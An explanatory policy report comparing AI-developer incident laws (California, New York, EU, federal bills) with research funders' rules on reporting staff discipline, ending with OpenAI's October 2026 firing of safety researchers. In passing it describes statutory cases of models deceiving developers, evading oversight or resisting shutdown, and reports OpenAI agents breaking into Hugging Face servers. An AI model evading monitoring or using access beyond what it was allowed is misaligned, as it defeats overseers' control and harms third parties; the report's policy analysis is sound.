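# Should AI developers have to report safety-relevant findings, leave and discipline involving senior staff?

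## What a duty to report on senior staff would cover, and what AI developers must report now

A personnel report is a notice that an employer must send to an outside body about a finding, leave or disciplinary action involving a named senior person. Two American research funders, the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), require universities to send such notices when a lead researcher faces discipline over harassment or similar conduct. Recent laws in California and the European Union require companies that train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models to report on models and accidents, and a New York law will do so from January 2027. It is a separate question whether these companies should also have to report on senior staff whose conduct bears on the safety of an AI system.

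In a hypothetical case, a California company sells an AI model to millions of people. Before the release, its head of safety testing signed a summary stating that the model gave no useful help with biological weapons. Four months later, an engineer notices that the scores in the summary don't match the raw logs. The company puts the head of testing on paid leave, hires a law firm to find out whether somebody altered the results, and tells other staff that a colleague is taking some time away. It keeps selling the model. Who outside the company would have to hear about this?

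Under current law, the developer probably doesn't have to tell anyone, at least while the investigation is under way. Looking at each event in the story separately helps explain why, since a reporting rule could apply to any of them.

### Leave, findings, discipline and the people they concern

Administrative leave is temporary removal from duties, often while an investigation is still under way. A rule would have to exclude medical and family leave. A finding is the employer's conclusion, after its own process, that a person broke a policy or a law. Under the NSF's rule, a finding is final only once the person has exhausted any appeals. A disciplinary action is a sanction or restriction the employer imposes, from loss of management duties to dismissal.

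A rule's trigger, the event that starts the duty to report and its deadline, largely determines what the outside body learns. If the trigger is leave, a regulator hears about the head of testing in the first week, when the company knows least and the person may well be innocent. If the trigger is a finding, the regulator hears months later, or never hears at all if the head of testing resigns in the second month and the company drops the inquiry without reaching a conclusion.

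Key personnel are the people a reporting rule covers. In a research grant, they are the principal investigator, who directs the project, and anyone else named in the award. An AI company has no award document, so the rule itself would need to list them. The list should include the head of safety testing. It is less clear whether it should include the engineer who maintains the test software or a chief executive who overrules the testers.

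"Safety" also has two meanings here. The funders' rules concern workplace safety, which means protecting colleagues from harassment or harm, while AI safety means preventing serious harm from AI systems. If the head of testing had gone on leave because a subordinate complained of harassment, the case would resemble the ones that universities report. Altered test scores may matter a great deal to people outside the office even if they injure nobody in it.

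Finally, a report need not be public. It can go confidentially to only a regulator, a funder or an auditor. This matters to the person on leave, because a groundless suspicion is unpleasant in an agency's files but could end a career if it appeared on the company's website.

### California

California's main law on advanced AI is the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a broadly capable model using more than 10^26 computing operations. It places heavier duties on large frontier developers, those that together with their affiliates had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

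Every frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. Where the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. The definition of an incident has four parts:

- unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts and that determine its outputs), or their modification or removal, resulting in death or bodily injury;
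- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass, where "catastrophic" means more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident involving, for example, a model's help with a weapon or its escape from control;
- loss of control of a model, causing death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deceptive techniques against its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

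The hypothetical case meets none of them. Nobody has been harmed, and the suspected deceiver is an employee, while California counts deception as an incident only when a model deceives.

The legislature considered a wider definition. The July 2025 version, described in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), covered any unauthorized access to the weights, whether or not it hurt anyone. Legislators later limited some categories to incidents "that actually result in harm," in the words of another analysis by the committee. Even the July version would not have covered the altered scores, because it too listed only things that happen to models or that models do.

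The company's main legal risk comes from other parts of the statute, which require a large developer to publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results with each new model, and prohibit any frontier developer from making a materially false or misleading statement about such risk. The ban exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances, so a company that published the altered scores unknowingly has a defence for the original publication. That defence seems unlikely to cover repeating the claim after the engineer has shown management the logs. But the statute does not expressly require the company to tell the state that a published summary was wrong, or to identify the person responsible.

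A large developer must also send the Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of its models, with written updates "as appropriate." If the suspect scores had fed into one of those assessments, the state might receive a correction about the model this way. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* describes the state's online portal, which takes two kinds of confidential report, critical safety incidents and the periodic summaries. SB 53 exempts both from the state's public records law.

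SB 53 does not require a developer to name a responsible officer to the state, or to report that one has left, gone on leave or faced discipline. It does require an internal channel through which safety staff can raise concerns anonymously. The company must share those concerns with its officers and directors every quarter, but not with any officer or director whom the employee has accused. That exception is a sensible precaution, but the accusation stays inside the company unless an employee reports it elsewhere.

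### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, the RAISE Act, sets a shorter reporting deadline. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. It uses California's threshold for a large frontier developer, $500 million in annual revenue, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Reports go to a new office within the state's Department of Financial Services. Fees on the developers fund the office, according to the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*.

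Under the New York State Senate's published text, a frontier developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred. Wiley's alert, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, notes that the 72 hours can also start earlier, when the developer learns facts "sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that there has been an incident. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must report it within 24 hours to law enforcement or a public safety agency.

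That earlier trigger requires a company to report a well-founded suspicion before it has finished investigating, as a duty to report leave would. New York's legislators have therefore accepted early and possibly mistaken reports about models, which harm a company's standing for a while if they prove wrong. This is only a partial precedent for reports about staff, because a mistaken report may do a person damage that an amended filing cannot repair.

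According to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, incident reports filed under the act are exempt from the state's public records law, but from 2028 the office must publish an anonymized, aggregated account of them each year.

Large developers must also file a disclosure statement about themselves. AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments* lists its contents as the business's identity, its principal place of business, its New York offices and, for privately or closely held companies, the owners of 5 percent or more. The list doesn't include who runs the company's safety work, but a summary can leave things out, so the statute's full text would need to be checked. Illinois' SB 315 needs the same line-by-line check before anyone can say that no American state requires AI developers to report on personnel.

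### The European Union

The EU's AI Act sets safety duties for the makers of the largest general-purpose models, and a Code of Practice explains how a company can meet them. The Act's threshold is 10^25 computing operations for a model deployed in the EU, a tenth of California's figure, according to *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for laboratory staff published by the AI evaluation organization METR. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the Code's chapter on safety and security. A company that has not signed, such as Meta, must show by other adequate means that it complies with the Act.

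Signatories must report serious incidents to the European AI Office by a deadline that depends on the harm: two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach (including theft of model weights), ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. They must send updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that. Kodama and Chen expected enforcement to begin in August 2026.

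Serious-incident reports under European law must describe the chain of events and analyse the root causes, so they could cover an individual's conduct, at least indirectly. If the company in the invented case had released its model on the basis of altered scores, and someone had died as a result, an honest report would have to explain what happened in the testing team. But the duty would begin only with the death, so the company would have no serious incident to analyse while the only known facts were mismatched scores and an employee on leave.

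The Code also requires signatories to keep their risk management staff independent and properly funded, and to protect models against insiders as well as outside thieves. Kodama and Chen list no duty to tell the AI Office when the head of a risk management team changes or comes under investigation. They warn that their guide is no substitute for the official texts, so the omission suggests that no such duty exists but doesn't prove it.

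### Bills before Congress

Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a bill on incident notification on June 25, 2026, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). It is meant to give the government what his office's *Rep. Moran Introduces AI Incident Reporting Act* calls a "clear and formal mechanism to learn when something goes wrong." PolicyRisk's *HR9477* lists two cosponsors, both of whom joined in late August, and no recorded votes.

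The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) would require developers designated by the Secretary of Commerce to report certain events to the Secretary within seven days of knowing or reasonably believing that they have occurred. The list is much broader than California's. Even if no one had been hurt, developers would have to report events such as a model's attempts to evade oversight or resist shutdown, credible attempts to steal weights, unprompted signs that a model can greatly speed up AI research, incidents that only luck prevented, and capabilities that could seriously help people trying to make biological weapons.

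This changes the invented case only if the company reruns the tests honestly and finds that the model does give dangerous help. It must then report that capability within a week, and the report must include, so far as the company knows, any "safeguard failure, or other relevant causal or contextual information," which plainly covers the altered scores. If the rerun finds the model harmless, the company has nothing to report, even though somebody in charge of safety testing falsified results. A personnel trigger would cover that second situation. Advocates and critics of such a trigger would have to argue, in large part, over whether a regulator needs to know about falsified results when the model is harmless.

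Under Moran's bill, leave, findings or discipline would not in themselves trigger a report. A report must mention any known or suspected "threat actor," so it might name an employee who stole weights. The Secretary could also add other kinds of incident by rulemaking if they relate to serious harm to national security or public safety, and falsified safety tests might qualify. The information would be exempt from public disclosure, but the Secretary would have to inform ten congressional leaders and committee chairs of each report, usually within 30 days, so an employee's name could reach them.

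Other federal proposals are less relevant here. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Moran sponsors with the California Democrat Ted Lieu, would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to slow or shut down dangerous models and would also require incident reports, according to POLITICO's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). The AI Foundation Model Transparency Act concerns public disclosure of how companies train their models, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Transparency Requirements Emerge as Congress Crafts Framework* (2026). In September senators were discussing a measure that would let the Secretary of Commerce demand proof of reasonable precautions and send in government auditors, and would also block some state AI laws. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) described the measure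 as unlikely to become law, since President Trump had suggested that he would not sign new rules.

The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, comes closest to creating a duty to name officers. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it with a bipartisan group on July 23, 2026, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows it in committee. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would set a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. Its definition of an incident, like California's, does not cover an employee altering test scores.

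The companies with the highest revenues and spending would also have to retain a licensed outside verifier. If the verifier determined that its earlier favourable assessment no longer held, it would have seven days to tell the Under Secretary. Altered test scores could well lead it to that conclusion if it learned of them. It would have a right to records and staff on request, but it might not know which ones to request.

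Large developers would also have to pay for a yearly independent audit, which must assess how the company designates and empowers the "senior personnel responsible for implementation" of its safety framework. An auditor who found the head of testing absent would have good reason to ask about it, but the audit might be eleven months away. Each large developer would also have to register with the Under Secretary, name primary, secondary and tertiary points of contact, and renew the registration by the date of any material change. These contacts need not be senior or work on safety. If the head of testing were a contact and the company replaced them, the Under Secretary would receive the new contact's name, but the company would not have to explain the change.

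## How research funders make institutions report on lead researchers

Research grants require much more reporting on personnel than the AI laws and bills, which require at most a list of contacts. If a university puts a physicist on leave because a student has complained of harassment, and the National Science Foundation (NSF) is funding the physicist's work, the university has ten business days to give NSF the physicist's name and the reason for the leave. The university agreed to this requirement when it accepted the grant.

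### The NSF term

NSF funds basic research in science and engineering at about 3,000 American universities and other organizations. NSF's *Notification Requirements Regarding Findings of Sexual Harassment* (2018) set out the reporting condition. It has applied to new awards, and to new funding for existing ones, since October 22, 2018.

The condition covers the principal investigator and any co-principal investigators, whom NSF considers "in a position of trust." The institution must also deal with harassment by anyone else the grant supports, such as a technician or a postdoctoral researcher, but doesn't have to report it to NSF.

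Institutions must report if either of two events occurs. The first is a final finding that the researcher broke a policy or law on sexual harassment, other harassment or sexual assault. A criminal conviction for a sexual offense counts as a finding.

The other event that institutions must report is administrative leave or any other "administrative action." NSF defines this term broadly to include any suspension or removal and any restriction on teaching, advising, mentoring, research, management duties or presence on campus. The action may relate to an investigation still under way. The institution has ten business days to report, counted from the finding or from the leave or action, whichever comes first.

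NSF (2021) interpreted "administrative action" broadly in its answers to universities' frequently asked questions. An institution must report interim measures such as no-contact orders, changed work schedules and a new supervisor for the person who complained. It must also report a department head's email telling a professor not to be alone in the lab with students, if the institution regards that instruction as an administrative action.

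One university told NSF that its coordinator was worried about reporting people before any finding of guilt. NSF replied that it needs to know early so it can judge whether the researcher can still run the project and supervise students or somebody else should take over. NSF had already turned down a request to drop interim measures from its 2018 draft.

Some cases never reach NSF. An institution doesn't have to report a bare allegation, or a settlement without a finding or admission of a violation, unless it has also imposed leave or some other restriction, so a university that settles quickly may never have to notify NSF. If the researcher resigns during an investigation, the institution's own procedures decide whether the investigation continues. NSF will learn of the resignation because someone has to take over the grant, but it may not learn the reason unless the university had already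 imposed a restriction.

### What NSF receives and what it can do

The notice comes from the institution's authorized organizational representative, the official who acts for it in dealings over grants. It must contain:

- the award number and the researcher's name;
- the type of event, either a finding or a leave or other action;
- a description of the finding and of anything the institution has done about it;
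- the reasons for any leave or action, and its conditions.

The institution's report must not contain anything that identifies a complainant or anyone else involved. The conduct doesn't need to be connected to the funded project, so a university must report a professor it suspends for harassing a student in an unrelated class.

Some universities disliked having to report through the grants official, because they normally limit knowledge of harassment cases to a small group that doesn't include the grants office. NSF insisted, reasoning that the grants office understands how a researcher's absence would affect the project.

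Within NSF, the notices go directly to a civil rights office, not to the program officers who manage grants. The office shares them only with staff who need to know, but their secrecy isn't guaranteed. When a questioner pointed out that people could request the notices under the Freedom of Information Act, NSF didn't dispute it and promised to handle them in line with that act and the Privacy Act. California's legislature gave AI companies firmer protection by exempting their incident reports from the state's public records law.

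An accused researcher also has reason to worry because the term doesn't require the university to notify NSF again if it clears them and lifts the restrictions. NSF will probably find out anyway, since it expects to stay in touch with the institution until the measures end, and the institution can send an update at any time.

NSF then weighs at least four factors: the safety and security of the people the award supports, the overall effect on the funded work, the continued progress of taxpayers' investments in science and scientists, and whether the institution has done enough to keep the project going. After consulting the institution, NSF can begin to substitute or remove the researcher, or it can reduce the award. If neither step is available or adequate, it can suspend or terminate the award. The institution may also propose a substitute at any time. Students and junior staff in the lab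 can carry on under a new leader but may lose their pay if the grant ends, so the milder options matter a great deal to them.

Under the policy that NSF described in 2021, a notice had no effect on a researcher's later proposals. NSF also said that it wouldn't hold several notices against an institution, since they might reflect a serious effort to deal with harassment. This reassurance is sensible, because institutions would soon report less if a funder penalized them for reporting.

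The term is still in force. NSF's *Grant General Conditions (GC-1)* (2026), which apply to new grants and funding amendments from July 31, 2026, set out the full duty in Term 49. The triggers, the deadline and NSF's powers are the same as in 2018. Institutions now send the notices to NSF's Office of Civil Rights instead of its Office of Diversity and Inclusion. NSF tells institutions on its website that every research award includes the requirement.

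### NIH's broader grounds and later trigger

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US government funder of medical research, imposes a similar duty with a stronger legal basis. NSF wrote its reporting term itself, whereas Congress used the Consolidated Appropriations Act, 2022, to order NIH to require notices. NIH put the order into effect (NIH, 2022) and dates the duty from July 9, 2022.

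NIH's rule covers more people than NSF's, because it applies to principal investigators and to the other senior or key personnel whom NIH names in the award notice. It also covers more kinds of conduct: harassment, bullying, retaliation and hostile working conditions. NSF's term covers harassment unrelated to sex only where federal civil rights law protects the victims. A professor who humiliates everyone in the lab, whatever their sex, race or disability, might fall outside NSF's term but would be covered by NIH's rule. NIH's rule would also cover a professor who punishes a junior colleague for making a complaint.

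But the reporting requirement is narrower. The institution must notify NIH within 30 days of removing the person from their position or otherwise disciplining them because of such concerns, even if it hasn't made a final finding. A leave meant to protect everyone during an investigation may not count, because it isn't clearly a removal or a punishment, and a no-contact order is even less likely to count.

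NIH can sometimes also learn of these earlier measures from requests for approval, which institutions must submit when a key person's status changes significantly. Since 2020, NIH has expected institutions to mention whether concerns about safety or the working environment prompted the request. NIH would probably learn of a researcher's leave this way if it lasted long enough, but it might not learn of lighter restrictions.

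An institution's notice to NIH must name the official submitting it and the person concerned, describe the concerns and the action taken, and estimate any effect on the funded work. If the concerns affect the person's ability to lead the project, the institution needs NIH's approval for a replacement. *National Institutes of Health Generally Implemented the Safe Workplace Federal Reporting Requirement* (2025), an audit by the Office of Inspector General at HHS, NIH's parent department, led to three recommendations.

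### The 2026 additions

Researchers could escape much of this by resigning. NIH said in 2021 that it was constrained from investigating sexual misconduct once the accused person had left the institution, according to a House committee's letter to NIH reproduced in The Cancer Letter's *House committee asks NIH about “pervasive culture of sexual harassment” in research*. In a September article about the new rules, NIH (2026) wrote that some institutions closed their investigations when the researcher left. It added that some researchers resigned quietly and then tried to take their NIH grants to new employers that knew nothing of the allegations.

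Congress responded with a short section in Public Law 119-75, enacted on February 3, 2026. In an August notice to institutions, NOT-OD-26-097, NIH (2026) explained the changes. There are three main changes.

As a condition of continued funding, NIH requires institutions to complete any investigation into a principal investigator or key person over harassment, bullying, retaliation or hostile working conditions, even if the person leaves before it ends. This duty also covers people whom the institution first names in a later progress report.

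The statute may not cover a researcher who resigns after a complaint but before the university opens an investigation, because Congress referred to investigations that an institution has "undertaken." NIH reads the duty more broadly in its September article, which tells institutions that they must complete and document investigations when allegations arise, whether or not the person has left. But a university has much less power to make a former employee answer questions than a current one, so some of these investigations will presumably have to reach conclusions without hearing from the accused.

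NIH may refuse to transfer an award to a new institution while concerns about the researcher remain unresolved. In August it told institutions to "expect" a refusal in such cases, but in September it wrote only that it "may" refuse. The August notice lists six things an institution must do to resolve the concerns to NIH's satisfaction. Two concern the case itself: investigating and punishing misconduct, and telling NIH when a key person loses their position. The other four are general duties, such as maintaining a code of conduct and an easy way to report harassment.

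This is probably the most effective of the new powers, because it gives the researcher a reason to want the investigation finished. But it doesn't work on a researcher who is willing to give up the grant.

**Sharing the results.** NIH can pass investigation reports and their conclusions to other institutions it funds, so a researcher's new employer can use them to decide whether to go ahead with the appointment. This arrangement doesn't cover a drug company with no NIH funding, which would receive no record unless the old employer chose to share it.

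### Whether NIH will share reports or only may

NIH describes the sharing in two ways in its August notice, so it is hard to tell how much will take place. In one passage, NIH writes that it "will share investigation reports, conclusions, and the results of any investigation" with any institution that receives one of its awards. Taken literally, this means NIH would send the file on a professor in Ohio to every university, hospital and institute it supports.

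NIH writes that it "may share relevant information" with other institutions on a "need-to-know basis" to evaluate a funding decision, assess risk, set conditions on an award, or protect people or research. It says any sharing must respect requirements on privacy, confidentiality and due process.

NIH attributes the first version to the act of Congress, but the act doesn't go that far. The U.S. Code's *Grant recipient requirements regarding harassment investigation and reporting* (2026) gives the director of NIH "the authority to share" reports "on an as needed basis," so the director can decide not to share them. NIH could adopt a policy of always using this authority, but automatic circulation to every grantee would be hard to reconcile with "as needed." In the September article, NIH again wrote that it "may" share outcomes. The statute, the end of the notice and NIH's later explanation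 therefore all support the cautious reading, which is very likely right.

The wording still matters to a university writing up an investigation now, because NIH might pass on a single line stating the outcome or the whole report, which could contain accounts from students and colleagues. NSF avoids much of this problem by keeping everyone but the accused out of its notices. The 2026 law has no such ban, so witnesses must rely on general privacy rules and NIH's restraint. The law allows the director to issue regulations, which could settle the matter.

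### NASA, Wellcome and UK Research and Innovation

The US space agency, NASA, modelled its rule on NSF's. Its notice in the Federal Register (2020) covers principal investigators and co-investigators and uses the same two triggers. NASA first proposed a deadline of seven business days, but changed this to ten after Brigham Young University argued that different rules at different agencies would add work and cause confusion. The Council on Governmental Relations, an association of research institutions, asked NASA to narrow the reporting of interim measures. NASA refused, mainly to stay consistent with NSF, and added that it trusted institutions to keep using such measures when appropriate.

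NASA's rule still differs from NSF's in two small ways. NASA counts the ten days from the date the institution decides leave is necessary, which may be slightly before the leave begins. It also requires the lead institution to write the reporting duty into any subcontract that involves a co-investigator, and holds the lead institution responsible for the reports, while NSF takes a report directly from the subcontractor.

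Wellcome, a British charitable foundation that funds health research, requires much earlier notice. Under its *Bullying, harassment, abuse and harm policy*, last updated in April 2023, institutions must tell Wellcome when they open a formal investigation, before anyone has gone on leave or reached a conclusion. The policy covers grantholders, students and fieldworkers, among others.

Although Wellcome requires a report this early, it limits what information it collects and who can see it. The first report needs only a brief factual statement, such as "bullying of junior staff members in a research group," and Wellcome asks for the person's name only if it considers this necessary. The holders of four named posts have access to the files, and other staff see them only if they need to. The institution must report again at the end of the investigation and after any appeal, so Wellcome, unlike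 NSF, is sure to hear if the person is cleared. Wellcome keeps the record for up to five years if the institution rejects the allegation, and for up to ten if the institution upholds it, or longer if a sanction is still running.

Wellcome can impose heavier sanctions than NSF. It may remove a person from a grant, stop them from supervising doctoral students on its programmes, or bar them from applying again, temporarily or permanently. It may also refuse applications from an institution that failed to keep it informed and, in extreme cases, suspend the institution's funding. An institution applying for funding must confirm that the lead applicant has no active warning or sanction for such conduct. If the applicant arrived less than a year ago, Wellcome expects the institution to check with the previous employer.

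UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), Britain's largest public research funder, requires institutions to notify it only at the end of their own process, if they uphold an allegation against someone directly involved in work it funds. The requirement is in UKRI's *Preventing harm (safeguarding) in research and innovation policy* (2024), which dates from 2020 and has since changed only in its web links. The notice describes the allegation, the findings, any discipline or remedy, and any changes to the institution's own practices. UKRI asks for it "in a timely manner" but sets no deadline in days.

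UKRI can also ask an institution how many allegations it has received, whether it investigated them and how they ended. This gives UKRI some information about cases in which no complaint was upheld, without naming anyone. If an institution fails to keep UKRI informed or to carry out an agreed improvement plan, UKRI can send a formal letter, suspend grants, refuse new applications and finally terminate funding. *Preventing bullying and harassment in research and innovation*, a UKRI page updated in May 2026, says that grant terms still require notices of upheld allegations and that UKRI is working to "mature" the way it manages them.

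Early triggers also exist outside Britain. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), an American charity, requires institutions to notify it within five business days of the start of a formal investigation, according to Michigan State University's *Harassment Reporting Requirements by Agency/Entity in Brief*.

### One case under six rules

Suppose one professor holds grants from all of these funders. The university opens a formal investigation on Monday, March 2, 2026. A week later it orders the professor to stay away from the student who complained. On June 1 it upholds the complaint and bars the professor from supervising students for two years. The professor appeals and loses in September.

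The university must notify HHMI by March 9 and should notify Wellcome at about the same time. Because of the no-contact order, it must also notify NSF and NASA by March 23. NIH's 30-day reporting period starts only when the researcher is disciplined in June, so the deadline for notifying NIH is July 1. The university notifies UKRI at some point after it upholds the complaint.

If the professor resigns in May instead, HHMI, Wellcome, NSF and NASA will already know about the case. NIH will not have received a disciplinary notice, but the university must still finish its investigation and should mention the concerns when it asks NIH to approve a new project leader. UKRI might never hear about the case, because it requires the university to complete the investigation only "wherever possible."

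| Funder | People covered | Grounds | What starts the duty | Deadline | If the person leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSF | Principal and co-principal investigators | Sexual harassment, sexual assault, harassment of people protected by civil rights law | Final finding, or leave or other administrative action, including during an investigation | Ten business days from whichever comes first | The institution's own procedures decide whether to finish |
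| NIH | Principal investigators and other key personnel | Harassment, bullying, retaliation, hostile working conditions | Removal or discipline | 30 days | The institution must finish; NIH may refuse to move the grant and may share the results |
| NASA | Principal investigators and co-investigators | Same as NSF | Same as NSF | Ten business days | No specific provision |
| Wellcome | Anyone associated with a grant, and lead applicants, sponsors and supervisors | Bullying, harassment, abuse and harm | Opening of a formal investigation, then its outcome and any appeal | No number of days | The institution should finish wherever possible |
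| UKRI | Anyone directly involved in funded work | Sexual exploitation, abuse and harassment, bullying, psychological abuse, physical violence | Upheld allegation | "In a timely manner" | The institution must finish wherever possible |

### Harassment and dangerous research

All of these rules concern how researchers treat other people, and the duty to report doesn't depend on whether the research itself is dangerous. Under these rules, a university must report a historian for harassing a student but need not report a virologist for handling a lethal pathogen carelessly.

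Separate NSF grant conditions cover dishonest research and dangerous research. Under the condition on dishonest research, an institution must notify NSF of any allegation of research misconduct that it concludes "has substance and requires an investigation." NSF's regulations define research misconduct as fabrication, falsification or plagiarism. The case of the AI company's head of safety testing, whose signed summary didn't match the raw logs, would fit this duty far better than the one on harassment. The institution must notify NSF before it has investigated, whether or not it has put anyone on leave.

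A separate term covers biological research that could cause serious harm if misused. Institutions that work with certain dangerous pathogens must have a standing committee to review the research and must register their use of the pathogens with the government. In the rare cases where NSF funds work on enhanced pathogens that could cause a pandemic, it must also approve a plan to reduce the risks. These controls apply to the experiment, whoever runs it, and the term does not require anyone to report that the lead scientist has gone on leave or been disciplined.

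The funders' rules are a good precedent for the mechanics of a personnel report, such as its triggers, deadlines and contents, but a much weaker one for its purpose. A university can usually tell whether a complaint concerns harassment, because it has a written policy and years of earlier cases for comparison. An AI company would have to decide whether a senior employee's conduct had made a model more dangerous, possibly within ten business days.

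## What became known in personnel disputes at AI companies

OpenAI dismissed three of its safety researchers around October 1, 2026. It had no reporting duty like the one NSF imposes on universities, and the public learned of the dismissals from *The Wall Street Journal*. More came out over the next seven weeks through social media posts, press interviews and a letter from members of Congress. OpenAI has still not said publicly what the three did.

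### Three safety researchers at OpenAI, October 2026

Before they joined OpenAI, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni led a 2025 paper on "chain of thought," the working notes a reasoning model writes as it solves a problem. They argued that developers should preserve this record because the notes give a rare view of how AI systems make decisions. Jasmine Wang, a program manager on OpenAI's safety team, was a co-author. None of the three was an executive, so a reporting rule might not have covered them.

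*The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a *Wall Street Journal* investigation from later in October syndicated in the Hindustan Times, gives the fullest account of what led to the dismissals. Over the summer, employees of AI companies were discussing new designs that could reason for longer while writing down less of their reasoning. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the safety nonprofit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal that companies should avoid such designs. Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI Slack channel whose members included the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. By August, Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal. Balesni says that OpenAI authorized him to discuss it with Greenblatt, and that he removed company secrets before sharing it.

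Korbak had a separate reason to talk to Greenblatt. In July, hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and OpenAI agreed to let METR investigate. Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for the inquiry, and METR hired Greenblatt to help read the logs. Korbak says that he and Greenblatt communicated on OpenAI's Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

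On September 1 the technology news site The Information reported that OpenAI's latest model, Astra, used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Within weeks OpenAI opened an investigation into the leak. Its security staff called in Balesni, Korbak and Wang, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. Some of the three had set their Signal chats with Greenblatt to delete messages automatically. A week later OpenAI summoned the three to simultaneous meetings at 2 p.m. and dismissed them. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* dates the dismissals to October 1, the day the *Journal* broke the story.

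OpenAI first said that the three people it had fired had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures," according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026). It declined to name them, according to commentator Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, which quotes the *Journal*'s first report. People familiar with the matter told the *Journal* that the three had allegedly passed confidential information to an outside safety organization. OpenAI said the misconduct went further than that, and that it had fired nobody for raising safety concerns.

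On October 8 the three researchers published a four-page letter to OpenAI's board and its safety committees. They denied leaking to The Information or acting improperly in their dealings with METR. They urged OpenAI to preserve people's ability to monitor its models, to spell out how employees may work with outside safety groups, and to keep its promise to embed outside auditors. An OpenAI research leader told staff in a memo that the company "strongly agreed" with the letter's recommendations.

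Each of the three also described the reason OpenAI gave for dismissing them. Korbak said in a post, reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), that OpenAI's stated reason was how he had communicated with METR. He says OpenAI told him this only orally and gave no details of what he had said or when. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote. He believes the real reason was his months of warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

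Balesni wrote that OpenAI had accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organizations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes his view that OpenAI fired the three "for prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation."

Wang says OpenAI gave her a different reason, that she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her the access for recruiting work and failed to remove it when she asked nearly a year earlier. She says she opened a sensitive message by mistake in September, reported it immediately and told no one else what it contained.

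**OpenAI's second statement.** On October 9 the company's research leaders replied in a statement that Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* prints in full. They wrote that the investigation had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter," but did not describe the breach, explaining that OpenAI generally keeps individual employment matters private. They also wrote that OpenAI is "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes, which implies that it does not consider the researchers' actions to be such mistakes. OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct involving several violations, but gave no details.

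The two accounts are at least partly compatible. An employee can break a rule on confidential information while doing sincere safety work, and a company can enforce that rule more strictly against people who annoy it. OpenAI has not publicly said what information the three mishandled, who received it, or whether colleagues had done the same without losing their jobs. An outsider would need these details to judge between the accounts.

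Some details favour each side. OpenAI says it had not approved the use of Signal, and Korbak doesn't deny using it, though he calls disappearing messages a "basic security best practice" in Silicon Valley. Balesni and Korbak say OpenAI's leaders cited those messages as a reason for dismissing them. A spokeswoman told the *Journal* that using Signal was not the only reason. She also said the company had no problem with Wang's access to the email in itself, so it is unclear what OpenAI thinks Wang did wrong. Greenblatt denies giving confidential information to The Information.

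Twenty House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas, wrote to Altman on October 29. According to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026), they asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why OpenAI considered it grounds for dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or for talking to safety groups or oversight bodies. They requested answers by November 13, but OpenAI has no legal duty to reply to such a letter and does not appear to have published a response.

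Casar's group also complained that OpenAI's August 31 reply to a previous letter from Casar did not mention warnings from its own staff. Citing *The New York Times*, they wrote that two employees had told OpenAI's executives, months before the Hugging Face attack, that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives reportedly answered that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. If the lawmakers are right, OpenAI did not disclose these warnings even when a lawmaker asked about the attack.

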